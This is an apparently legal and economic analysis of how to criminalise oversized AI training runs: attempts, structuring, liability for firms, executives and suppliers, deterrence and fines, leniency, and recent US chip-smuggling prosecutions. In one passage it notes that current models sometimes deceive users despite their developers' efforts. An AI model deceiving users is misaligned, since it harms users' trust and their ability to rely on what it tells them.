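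Legislatures should not copy the presumption in Article II of the draft that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is aiming to create superintelligence. The presumption is useful between states because Article XII allows sabotage or military action against projects with that aim, and no government could prove the aim in time. In a criminal trial, however, it would relieve the prosecution of proving what the accused intended. The US Supreme Court rejected a presumption of this kind in the murder case *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979). A statute that defines the offence by the size of the training run does not need the presumption, because the prosecution would not have to prove an aim to create superintelligence.

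### Attempts and conspiracies

With 1,000 H100s, the company's run would take about 73 days and pass the Strict Threshold on the twelfth day. If inspectors arrived on the tenth day, they would find an unapproved run but not yet a prohibited one. The prosecutor could charge the company with the lesser offence or with attempting the greater one, using its plans and chip bookings as evidence of intent. An attempt normally requires both intent and a real step towards the crime. Starting the run would surely be enough, but buying chips might not be, since the buyer could have a lawful use for them.

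English law already makes it a crime to attempt almost any serious offence. US federal law has no such general rule, so Congress would have to make attempts a crime in the statute itself, as it did for chemical weapons. Federal law does have a general conspiracy offence, which requires an agreement between two or more people and at least one act to carry it out. This would suit AI training, where one employee buys the chips, another prepares the data and a third writes the code.

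The draft protects whistleblowers who report attempted or planned violations but does not require Parties to criminalize attempts and plans. In a country that had not done so, an employee who reported a planned run would be fully protected, but the police would have no crime to investigate.

### Counting linked runs and clusters together

A limit on each run or cluster gives developers a reason to divide a large project into smaller ones. Rahman (2026) warns in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that developers could divide training among sites that each stay below a registration threshold. Article V forbids splitting up covered clusters or rotating chips between sites to avoid monitoring, but Article IV has no matching rule that adds together successive runs on the same model.

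American banking law has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and a bank that knows several transactions on one day are for the same person must add them together. It is also a crime to "structure" transactions, which means breaking up a sum to avoid the report, even if the money comes from a lawful source and each deposit would be lawful by itself.

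The leading case shows why the mental element needs careful wording. Waldemar Ratzlaf brought $100,000 in cash to a Reno casino to pay part of a $160,000 debt. After learning that the casino and the banks would have to report a cash payment of that size, he bought cheques for less than $10,000 each from several banks. In 1994 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction by five votes to four, because the statute punished "willful" violations and prosecutors had not proved he knew that splitting the payment to avoid the reports was illegal. Later that year, Congress removed the need to prove such knowledge.

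An AI statute could copy both parts of the banking rule. The first would add up all the computation that goes into one model, whatever the dates, sites or company names, and all the chips that one person or group controls and uses for the same work. The second would make it a crime to divide runs or chips in order to avoid a limit, a report or an approval. The purpose requirement matters because companies also spread work across data centres for innocent reasons, such as the price of electricity. Current AI laws contain the first part. California's SB 53 counts later fine-tuning together with the original run, and the EU's AI Act refers to the cumulative computation used for training.

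### Can a technical body change a crime?

People must be able to find out what the criminal law forbids before they act. The European Convention on Human Rights, for example, bars a conviction for conduct that was not a crime at the time. A FLOP limit is unusually clear, but the Director-General of the Coalition Technical Body could lower it overnight, which would put an engineer in the middle of a lawful run in breach.

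American drug law offers a partial answer. Chemists were inventing new drugs faster than Congress could ban them, so Congress let the Attorney General ban a substance temporarily to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety. Daniel and Lyrissa Touby, charged with making a temporarily banned stimulant called "Euphoria", argued that only Congress could create crimes. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument in *Touby v. United States* (1991), because Congress had set the penalties and told the Attorney General what to consider. But the Attorney General had to give thirty days' notice, and an emergency change under the MIRI draft lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. If the same notice were required, an unapproved change would expire before anyone could be prosecuted for ignoring it. The Director-General is also not an American official, so someone in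 the US government would have to adopt each change.

A US Senate bill, the AI Risk Evaluation Act, takes the opposite approach. It covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, and according to Congress Docket, a site that summarises federal bills, the Energy Secretary could change that definition only by a rule that Congress approves. Developers would have ample warning of any change, but the process would be too slow for an emergency.

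The best solution may be to keep the criminal threshold stable and handle emergencies with individual orders. The national authority would order each affected developer to stop, and disobeying would be the crime. Nobody could then go to prison for missing an announcement. The authority can only send orders to developers it knows about, but a developer who concealed a run above the Monitored Threshold would already be guilty of training without approval.

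### Research and free speech

The offence of conducting banned research is much harder to defend. Article VIII forbids Parties to share banned research in any way, including by teaching or publishing it. A statute that applied this rule to individuals would punish people for what they wrote, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution makes difficult.

The nearest precedent ended without a clear result. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to print an article by the journalist Howard Morland that used unclassified sources to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. The government sought to stop it under the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information on nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone produces it. A federal judge blocked publication. Six months later a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case before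 any higher court ruled. *The Progressive* then published the article.

In the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it or post it online. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the program's source code was speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but accepted that national security can sometimes justify restrictions.

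Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they consider it necessary because better training methods would undermine the limits on computation. Even if they are right about the danger, a court would ask whether the government could have achieved the same goal while restricting speech less.

A legislature could partly meet the objection by treating experiments and publications separately. Running a prohibited experiment on a cluster of chips is conduct, much like running an unlicensed reactor, and courts give it far less protection than an article. For publications, one model is the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, cited by Scher and colleagues, which lets an agency order an inventor not to disclose an invention. An inventor who knowingly disobeys faces up to two years in prison, while one who obeys can claim compensation for the loss.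 Under a similar AI law, publishing a result would be a crime only if the researcher had already been ordered not to disclose it. The draft already calls for a secure way to report accidental discoveries, and a statute could protect anyone who used it promptly.

These measures would do nothing about a paper already online. An American court would probably strike down a broad ban on publishing AI research or read it narrowly, as the Supreme Court did with the chemical weapons statute in Bond. The objection hardly affects the other four offences, so a legislature could enact those first and deal with publications later.

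### Penalties in current AI laws

The main AI statutes rely on fines. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In the European Union, the AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, which brings extra testing and security duties. The European Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

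None of these laws forbids a training run because of its size. The 70-billion-parameter model, at 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, falls below all three thresholds, so the extra duties for the largest models would not apply to it. The AI Risk Evaluation Act would go further by forbidding developers to release the largest models unless they took part in a federal testing programme. But it too relies on a fine for enforcement, of at least $1 million a day, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In August 2026 the law firm Steptoe's selective *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) showed only one enacted federal law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which punishes people who publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones.

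### Bills with prison terms

In September 2026 legislators in Washington and London introduced bills that would imprison people for developing AI. Neither has become law.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the American bill on 23 September. Their summary of it, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes up to 20 years in prison for anyone who attempts to violate or circumvent the bill's prohibitions, and compares this with the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The bill has one fairly precise rule, a pause on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place.

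The permanent ban is much less precise. It covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and a prosecutor could argue that some models already on sale meet that definition. It also covers systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive humans, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Current models sometimes deceive users despite their developers' efforts to prevent it, so that clause might make much of the industry criminal as soon as the ban took effect. A court would want a narrower definition before imposing a 20-year prison sentence.

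The bill has support from some people whose work it would restrict, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. But Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. The bill will lapse when that Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

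The British bill has more detailed offences. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted it with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it on 8 September. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, as published by ControlAI, defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or evade the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Anyone who intentionally works to develop such a system, or acts with reckless disregard for the risk of developing one, could go to prison for life. Good intentions and compliance with voluntary safety codes are no defence to the intentional offence.

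The bill relies mainly on recklessness, because few people would admit to building a machine that could defeat the army. Prosecutors must show that there was a substantial risk the accused's work could lead to superintelligence, and that a reasonable person with the same expertise would not have gone ahead. The court presumes a substantial risk if the work materially improved one of several listed AI abilities, such as hacking or manipulating people. A developer who ignored the government's prescribed precautions would also be presumed reckless unless there was evidence to the contrary. A company could start a run lawfully and discover at the end that the model had become good enough at hacking to trigger the presumption of substantial risk.

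The bill separately forbids intentional work on automating AI research, with the same maximum of life imprisonment, even if no superintelligence results. A FLOP limit would miss much of this work, so the offence fills a gap. It covers AI that carries out research "to a substantial extent" and shapes its direction without a human approving each main stage in advance. Lawyers would have to work out how much routine automation that includes, because large technology companies already use AI to write a substantial share of their code. Giving false information to conceal relevant facts carries up to two years in prison. The bill requires the government to monitor computing power but sets no limit on the size of a training run.

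The British government will not support the bill, although it is considering narrower measures on national security risks, according to Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Bills from individual members rarely become law without government support (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*).

Legislators have also proposed AI crimes unrelated to superintelligence. A bill in Tennessee would make some kinds of AI training a felony. An article in the National Law Review argued that the bill would expose developers to prosecution merely for training models capable of ordinary conversation, and that developers rarely control how others later adapt their models. These are fair criticisms of any offence that depends on what a model can do or how people use it, but they apply much less to a limit on computation, because the developer chooses the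 size of a run and can calculate it before starting.

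## Who is punished, and how large the penalty must be

One person may decide on a training run, but others write the code and outside companies supply the chips. The United States and Britain have different liability rules for deciding which of these people and companies a court can convict.

In this invented example, both countries have made it a crime to knowingly or recklessly train above the Strict Threshold. Larkfield AI has 60 employees and is worth $1 billion. Its head of training starts an illegal run of 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which needs 1,000 H100s for about 73 days. Larkfield buys 500 of the chips from a dealer and rents the rest from a cloud provider, which houses all 1,000. It tells the provider that the chips will be used only to answer customers' questions.

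### The firm

Under US federal law, a company is guilty of any crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. The Supreme Court accepted this rule in a 1909 case about illegal railway rebates. The employee's rank does not matter, and courts have convicted companies whose employees were disobeying instructions. Larkfield would therefore be guilty even if a junior engineer had started the run against orders, hoping to give the firm a better product.

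Some American courts have also let prosecutors combine what different employees knew. In 1987 a federal appeals court upheld the Bank of New England's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals. The trial judge had told jurors to add up the employees' knowledge. By that reasoning, if one Larkfield employee knew the number of chips and another knew how long they would run, the firm would count as knowing the size of the run. Other courts have been reluctant to combine employees' knowledge in this way.

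British prosecutors long had a much harder task because they had to show that the offender was the company's "directing mind and will". Courts held that even a chief executive might not have enough authority to qualify, according to Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026). The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 relaxed this test by making a company guilty if a senior manager committed fraud, bribery or a similar offence. This was Parliament's first significant change to the judge-made rules on corporate crime (Horder, *Corporate criminal liability under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, 2025). The Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended the senior-manager rule to every criminal offence from 29 June 2026, so it would automatically apply to a new AI crime.

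A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in managing all or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or in deciding how to manage them. For the company to be guilty, the manager must also have acted within their actual or apparent authority. Larkfield's head of training almost certainly qualifies as a senior manager, but the junior engineer does not, so the engineer's unauthorised run would make the firm guilty in the United States but not in Britain. If the head of training instead secretly used Larkfield's chips to build a model for a rival, an American court would probably acquit Larkfield, because nobody meant to benefit it. The British rule does not require an intent to benefit the company, and Osborne Clarke warn that a company could be guilty of a crime committed against it.

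The 2026 Act also does not excuse a company that tried hard to prevent the offence, although prosecutors can consider its efforts when deciding whether to charge it. It is uncertain how often they will use the rule. By July 2026 they had brought no cases under the 2023 test, although smb.london's *Taxi for “directing mind and will”! A suitable vehicle has arrived* reports that the director of the Serious Fraud Office called the 2023 reform the biggest boost in over a decade to the office's power to prosecute economic crime.

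The 2023 Act also created an offence of failing to prevent fraud. A large organisation is guilty if an employee, agent or other associate commits fraud to benefit it, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent this. Parliament could create a similar offence for illegal training runs. It would cover the junior engineer's run and give firms a reason to install software that halts any job nearing the threshold. But the definition of "large" would have to change. An organisation counts as large if it meets two of three tests: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover and more than £18 million in assets. Larkfield, with 60 employees and hardly any revenue, would be exempt. The number of chips a firm controls would be a better measure.

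### Executives

A chief executive who suspected that Larkfield's run was too large and did not ask would be guilty of recklessness. One who suspected nothing could still be guilty in the United States if Congress applied the responsible corporate officer doctrine, which began in food and drug law.

The first leading case was the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Joseph Dotterweich managed a company in Buffalo that bought drugs from manufacturers and resold them under its own label. Some of the drugs were adulterated or mislabelled. The jury convicted Dotterweich but could not agree about the company, and nobody proved that he had known of the shipments. The Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four because the statute did not require awareness of wrongdoing and covered everyone with a "responsible share" in the shipment. The majority feared that if only companies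 could be guilty, some would treat the fines as a licence fee for illegitimate business. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, arguing that guilt is personal and that Congress should have to say clearly that it wants to convict people who did nothing themselves.

In *United States v. Park* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the doctrine to a much larger firm. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a grocery chain with 36,000 employees. The Food and Drug Administration wrote to him in 1970 about unsanitary conditions in a Philadelphia warehouse, and the next year its inspectors found rodents in the Baltimore warehouse. Park said he had left sanitation to dependable subordinates. The Court upheld his conviction. It reasoned that executives with the necessary authority must set up measures to prevent violations as well as correct those they find. If an executive claims to have been powerless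 to prevent the violation, prosecutors must prove otherwise beyond reasonable doubt. Park was fined $50 on each of five counts.

If a regulator had warned Larkfield a year earlier about a smaller unapproved run, its chief executive would be in much the same position as Park. But the doctrine has mostly supported light penalties. In 2016 an appeals court upheld three-month prison terms for Austin and Peter DeCoster, who ran an egg company behind a salmonella outbreak, and even those short terms were controversial. Twenty years in prison for failing to ask a question would be very hard to defend. A legislature could instead create a lesser offence of failing to supervise training, punished by fines and short prison terms, and keep long sentences for executives who acted knowingly or recklessly.

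### Engineers, cloud providers and chip sellers

In both countries, a person who intentionally helps commit a crime can receive the same punishment as the main offender. The Larkfield engineers who set up the run knowing its size are therefore guilty along with the head of training. A colleague who prepared the training text is not guilty, because they believed it was for a small approved model.

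Suppliers are harder to judge, because they usually know less and sell the same goods to lawful customers. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the U.S. Supreme Court held that merchants who sold sugar and yeast to illegal distillers had not joined the distillers' conspiracy merely by knowing what the buyers would do. Three years later, in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States*, it upheld the conspiracy conviction of a mail-order drug company that had sold a country doctor far more morphine than his patients could need. Morphine was a restricted drug with obvious potential for abuse, so the size of the orders was evidence that the company meant to help him break the law.

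An AI treaty would move chips from the sugar category towards the morphine category. An order for 500 H100s would still not be incriminating by itself, since many lawful businesses need that many. Larkfield's dealer would face a serious risk of criminal liability if it had also agreed to leave the sale out of the national register.

The cloud provider has better information. It knows how many chips Larkfield rents and for how long, so it can work out that those 500 chips alone could pass the Strict Threshold in about 23 days. But it may not know whether they are training a model or answering questions. American courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge only if the accused believed that a fact was highly probable and took steps to avoid confirming it, so a merely careless provider would escape punishment. Legislators could cover such providers by requiring them to check and report how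 large customers use their chips, and fining those that do not.

### The fine that would deter Larkfield

Convicting the right people achieves little if the penalty is too small to influence them. The standard way to estimate the necessary size comes from the economist Gary Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), first published in 1968. Becker assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money.

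Let G be Larkfield's gain from the run, F the fine, and p the probability that the authorities catch and fine the firm. On average, the run is then worth

G − p × F

A risk-neutral firm, meaning one that cares only about this average, will break the law whenever the average is above zero. To deter it, the fine must be at least G/p. If the run would earn Larkfield $500 million and the probability of punishment is 0.2, the fine must be at least $2.5 billion. But Larkfield is worth only $1 billion, so the most it can lose on average is 0.2 × $1 billion, or $200 million. Its expected gain is therefore at least $300 million, however large the fine.

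| Probability of punishment | Smallest fine that deters | Could Larkfield pay it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $10 billion | No |
| 0.2 | $2.5 billion | No |
| 0.5 | $1 billion | Only by giving up everything |
| 0.8 | $625 million | Yes |

At a probability of 0.2, the $1 million maximum in California's SB 53 would deter only violations worth less than $200,000.

Economists often recommend basing a fine on harm instead of gain. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) derives an ideal fine of harm divided by p, the probability of punishment, so that people still go ahead when an act benefits them more than it hurts others. That makes sense for a factory that emits some smoke. But a treaty that bans large training runs rests on the judgment that no private gain could justify the danger, so the fine has to exceed what the firm with the most to gain would earn.

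### Prison, disqualification and forfeiture

When offenders cannot pay a large enough fine, the state's remaining options are to punish them another way or to catch more of them. Polinsky and Shavell would use prison only to supplement fines, and only after fines have reached their limit, because prison costs the state money while a fine transfers it. They also see a use for prison even when the firm can pay a large enough fine. A firm can threaten a disobedient employee with dismissal or lower pay, but an employee expecting a large bonus might accept that risk. The firm can also promise in advance to cover an employee's fine, but it cannot serve the employee's prison sentence.

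Prison would probably deter Larkfield's staff more than its founders. If the head of training expects a $2 million bonus from the run, a penalty with a probability of 0.2 must feel at least as bad as losing $10 million. A few years in prison might well feel that bad. A founder who owns a fifth of the firm expects to gain $100 million, so the penalty would have to feel as bad as losing $500 million. Even a long sentence probably wouldn't feel that bad.

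Disqualification costs the state much less. British courts can already ban people from acting as company directors for up to fifteen years, and an AI statute could ban offenders from running an AI developer or using a covered chip cluster. A thirty-year-old researcher could lose a very lucrative career, but the ban would hardly affect someone about to retire.

Forfeiting the chips is a weak deterrent, since Larkfield's 500 chips would be worth about $16 million at 2025 prices. It is more useful for preventing a second run. Confiscating the model and its profits would deter more, because it removes the gain. If a court could recover the whole $500 million gain from a convicted firm, the extra fine needed for deterrence would fall from $2.5 billion to $2 billion. But someone can copy a finished model onto a few hard drives, so the court could never be sure that it had taken the only copy.

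### Certainty against severity

Raising a fine costs the government almost nothing, while inspectors and investigators are expensive. In the simplest version of the theory, the cheapest policy is therefore to catch few offenders and fine them as much as they can pay. But Larkfield can pay at most $1 billion, so doubling its fine from $2.5 billion to $5 billion leaves its expected loss at $200 million. Its expected loss would rise to $400 million if the probability of punishment doubled from 0.2 to 0.4.

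Becker showed that whether raising the probability or the size of a penalty deters more depends on the offender's attitude to risk. A risk-neutral offender responds equally to a one per cent increase in either. Someone who dislikes risk responds more to the larger penalty, while someone who likes risk responds more to the higher probability. Start-ups often behave like people who like risk, because their investors can lose only what they put in and expect most of their companies to fail, and this is a reason to spend money on detection.

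The evidence also favours certainty over severity, although most of it concerns street crime. The early studies Becker cited compared American states and usually found that seven serious crimes, such as robbery and burglary, responded more to the probability of conviction than to the severity of the punishment. Such comparisons cannot easily separate cause from effect, because a surge in crime can overwhelm the police and lower the conviction rate. Later reviews used better methods. In 2013 the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the chance of being caught deters crime much more reliably than longer sentences do. The economists Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary similarly found in 2017 that there was good evidence that policing reduces crime, and far less evidence that severe punishment does.

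An AI firm planning a 73-day training run with its lawyers might consider the maximum sentence more carefully than a burglar would. There is less research on companies, however. A 2016 review of corporate crime studies by Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues found that regular inspections combined with advice to the industry could reduce offending, and that a mixture of measures probably worked best. These findings fit the emphasis on detection, but there is no comparable data on illegal training runs. The evidence comes mostly from fields such as pollution and workplace safety, where offences are common and inspectors can learn from experience.

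Very severe penalties can also weaken enforcement, because jurors may hesitate to convict if the sentence seems excessive, and offenders may spend more on hiding. If the most severe penalty applies from a low threshold, offenders who cross it have less reason to stop. For example, if any run above 10^24 FLOP carried life imprisonment, Larkfield's staff would have no legal reason to stop once they had passed that point on the twelfth day. Penalties should rise with the size of the run, so that stopping sooner always means a shorter sentence.

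### Offenders who expect power or fear disaster

Some people might train a prohibited model for reasons that make the $500 million almost irrelevant. No fine can match the gain for someone who expects superintelligence to give them decisive power over everyone else. They may also expect that no court could punish them unless the project failed. People in the industry have taken the possibility of such power seriously. In 2017 Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's founders, warned their co-founder Elon Musk that the company structure then under discussion could give him absolute control of artificial general intelligence.

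Others might break the law because they believe they are averting a disaster. Anthropic has long justified building advanced models, which is legal, partly by arguing that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who care about safety should be at the front. Under a treaty, someone who was sure that a reckless rival was secretly ahead could use the same reasoning to justify an illegal training run, and might be willing to go to prison for it.

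Becker's model can in principle include such motives by making G very large, but it then implies that no available penalty is enough. The best response is to make the run physically difficult by controlling chips, and to concentrate on the people whose help the believer needs. A founder who wants to rule the world still depends on engineers, data-centre staff and suppliers. Most of them want to earn a salary and avoid prison, so ordinary deterrence can work on them even when it fails on the founder.

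### Objections to personal liability

One objection is that junior staff will take the blame. According to an article on the legal news site Mondaq, blame often "rolled downhill" under the old British test, so that an individual faced charges while the company escaped. Something similar happened in the United States after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people. Boeing reached an agreement to defer its prosecution, and prosecutors charged only one person, a technical pilot named Mark Forkner, whom a jury acquitted in 2022. Many people in the AI industry are in Forkner's position, with detailed technical knowledge and little say over what the company does. The senior-manager rule and a duty on executives to supervise would give prosecutors better targets, but prosecutors would still have to choose to pursue them.

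Personal liability may also drive researchers abroad. The risk is greatest if one country legislates alone or defines the offence vaguely. Most researchers would have little to fear from a limit on the size of training runs. If most countries with large chip clusters joined the treaty, researchers would also have fewer attractive places to go.

A more serious objection is that the threat of prison silences the people who know most. An engineer who realises three weeks into a run that it is illegal has already helped with it, so reporting the crime means confessing to it. Firms face a similar problem. Polinsky and Shavell cite work by the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen showing that a company may choose not to monitor its employees if what it discovers will be used to convict it.

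### Leniency for the first to report

Cartel law has long used leniency to deal with this problem. Companies that secretly fix prices leave few traces, and everyone who could testify is usually guilty. Since 1993 the US Justice Department has promised not to prosecute the first company to report a cartel before an investigation begins, provided that it cooperates and was not the ringleader. The promise also covers employees who confess and help. Companies that report later get no such guarantee, so each member has a reason to report first. Applications for leniency rose from about one a year to more than one a month. The economist Nathan Miller found in 2009 that the number of cartels discovered rose just after the change and then fell below its earlier level. Leniency would produce this pattern if it first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones, but discoveries would also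 fall if cartels had learned to hide better.

An illegal training run differs from a cartel because it may involve only one firm. Nobody at Larkfield worries that a competitor will confess first, so any race to confess has to be among its own staff and suppliers. Leniency for individuals therefore matters more than leniency for firms. If one engineer might report, all the others are more likely to be punished. If the head of training puts the probability of punishment at 0.5 instead of 0.2, a prison sentence that feels like losing $10 million has an expected cost of $5 million, well above the $2 million bonus.

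A firm that wants leniency should have to hand over the AI model and everything it has earned from it. In Polinsky and Shavell's economic model, the fine for an offender who confesses should be slightly below the expected fine for one who stays silent, so that confessing is attractive and deterrence hardly suffers. For Larkfield, that would mean a fine just under $200 million. If that were the only penalty, Larkfield could finish the AI model, confess, pay and keep more than $300 million. If it also had to give up the AI model and its earnings, Larkfield would not confess after a successful run, because silence would still be worth $300 million on average. It might confess early in the run, before it had much to give up, so the statute should offer its best terms then.

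The statute should also state the terms of leniency in advance. The Justice Department began offering leniency in 1978, but prosecutors could at first refuse it even to a company that met the conditions. The 1993 policy made it automatic for companies that came forward before an investigation. An engineer deciding whether to confess to a crime that carries a long prison sentence would need at least as firm a promise.

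## What prosecutions for smuggling AI chips show

Nobody has yet been tried for an oversized training run. The closest evidence on how such cases might go comes from prosecutions under US export controls, which require a licence to send listed goods abroad. These controls have covered advanced AI chips sent to China since October 2022, and federal prosecutors charged more than a dozen people with smuggling such chips there in 2025 and 2026.

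China never agreed to these controls and Chinese companies want the chips, so American investigators can expect little help in China. If China were a Party to an AI treaty, however, its government would have promised to look for the chips too.

### Prison for wilful violations, fines for the rest

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, anyone who wilfully breaks its export controls, or attempts or conspires to do so, faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. A separate smuggling law carries up to 10 years in prison.

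Wilfulness is harder to prove than knowledge of the facts. The Supreme Court explained what it requires in *Bryan v. United States* (1998). Sillasse Bryan, who had no licence to deal in guns, got other people to buy pistols for him in Ohio, assured them that he would file off the serial numbers, and sold the pistols on street corners in Brooklyn. The Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew he was breaking the law, but not that he knew about the licensing rule. Courts have since applied the same test to exports. An exporter who has never read the chip regulations can therefore be guilty if they knew the shipment was illegal in some way.

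Smugglers often supply this proof themselves. Stanley Yi Zheng, whom agents arrested in March 2026, allegedly replied to an accomplice's draft sales message: "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA." According to the Justice Department, he warned that the draft would attract the US government's attention, and wrote that if they only talked about China instead of writing about it, "no one can hold it as evidence".

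The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls, can impose civil fines on a company even if it did not know it was breaking the rules. The maximum fine is about $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher, so the fine for a $500 million shipment could reach $1 billion. BIS can also ban the company from exporting.

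BIS is reportedly reluctant to use this power against a company without evidence that it knew of the conduct, and its penalty guidelines treat such knowledge as a reason for a heavier fine. In 2023 BIS fined the hard-drive maker Seagate $300 million, then the agency's largest stand-alone civil penalty, for selling drives to the Chinese company Huawei. But Seagate knew who its customer was and disputed only whether the rule covered its drives. A chip maker whose distributor lied about the customer has a much better excuse.

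### Operation Gatekeeper

In October 2025, Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston-area shell company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The Wire China, which reconstructed the route from court documents, put the number at around 7,000 chips.

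Hsu bought the chips from the computer maker Lenovo. He told its compliance staff that they were for an American customer, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. The first order was for 60 circuit boards, each holding up to eight H100s, and cost $10.8 million. In November 2024 a courier collected the boards in North Carolina and flew them from New York to Singapore and then Hong Kong.

BIS agents detained the next shipment in Atlanta in February 2025, and Hsu switched to warehouses around New York. Workers there covered Nvidia's name with labels for an invented brand, SANDKYAN. The export papers described the chips as adapters, and the shipments went to Canada, probably on their way to China.

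In May someone told investigators about pallets of chips in a New Jersey warehouse. BIS sent an undercover agent and then quietly removed the chips. The smugglers thought thieves had taken them and offered the agent a $1 million ransom. They sent a team to check the chips, paid the money into an account the government controlled, and turned up with three trucks to collect them. Agents then detained the shipment. Across the operation, the government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash.

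Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, with sentencing set for February 2026. Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong, whom they accuse of directing the relabelling, and Benlin Yuan, whom they accuse of organising the team that checked the chips. Both pleaded not guilty. The complaint against Yuan alleges a conspiracy to violate the Export Control Reform Act, which carries a maximum sentence of 20 years (Justice Department, 2025). The complaint against Gong relies on the smuggling law, which has a lower maximum (Justice Department, *Criminal Complaint*, 2025).

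The two men's trial was due to start in June 2026, but a change in government policy complicated it. Hours after prosecutors announced the case in December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers in China. Defence lawyers argued that White House records of that decision might help prove their client's innocence. As Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026) reported, the judge ordered prosecutors to hand over the records and indicated that he might dismiss the case if they refused. He soon withdrew the order but delayed the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026).

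Prosecutors have a simple legal argument that nobody had licensed the exports when they took place, but jurors may still hesitate to imprison someone for sending China a product that the president has since agreed to sell there.

### The Super Micro servers

The largest case concerns servers, the computers that hold AI chips in data centres. In March 2026 the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced charges against Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the American manufacturer Super Micro Computer, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker. Sun has since pleaded guilty, while the charges against Liaw and Chang remain allegations.

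According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought servers for about $2.5 billion in 2024 and 2025 and pretended they were for its own use. Super Micro shipped many of them from the United States to Taiwan and on to the buyer, which had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China. Prosecutors say servers worth at least $510 million reached China in a few weeks in April and May 2025.

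When Super Micro's auditors came to check the servers in August 2025, the conspirators allegedly showed them thousands of non-working replicas. The auditors recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). In December, before a Commerce Department inspection, surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and moving them onto replicas. When prosecutors announced the charges, they did not explain what had first made them suspicious.

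Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, as AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reported, and EconoTimes gives September 2027 as the sentencing date. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang is still at large. On 8 December prosecutors added Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese national, to the case in a new indictment, announced in the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Shao allegedly used front companies to hide that orders were for customers in China and for Megaspeed, a Singapore company, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

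Super Micro itself is not a defendant. Prosecutors could arguably have charged it for its employees' crimes, since they allege the scheme was meant to increase sales. But the scheme deceived Super Micro's compliance team, which is a good reason for leniency.

### Tampa and Los Angeles

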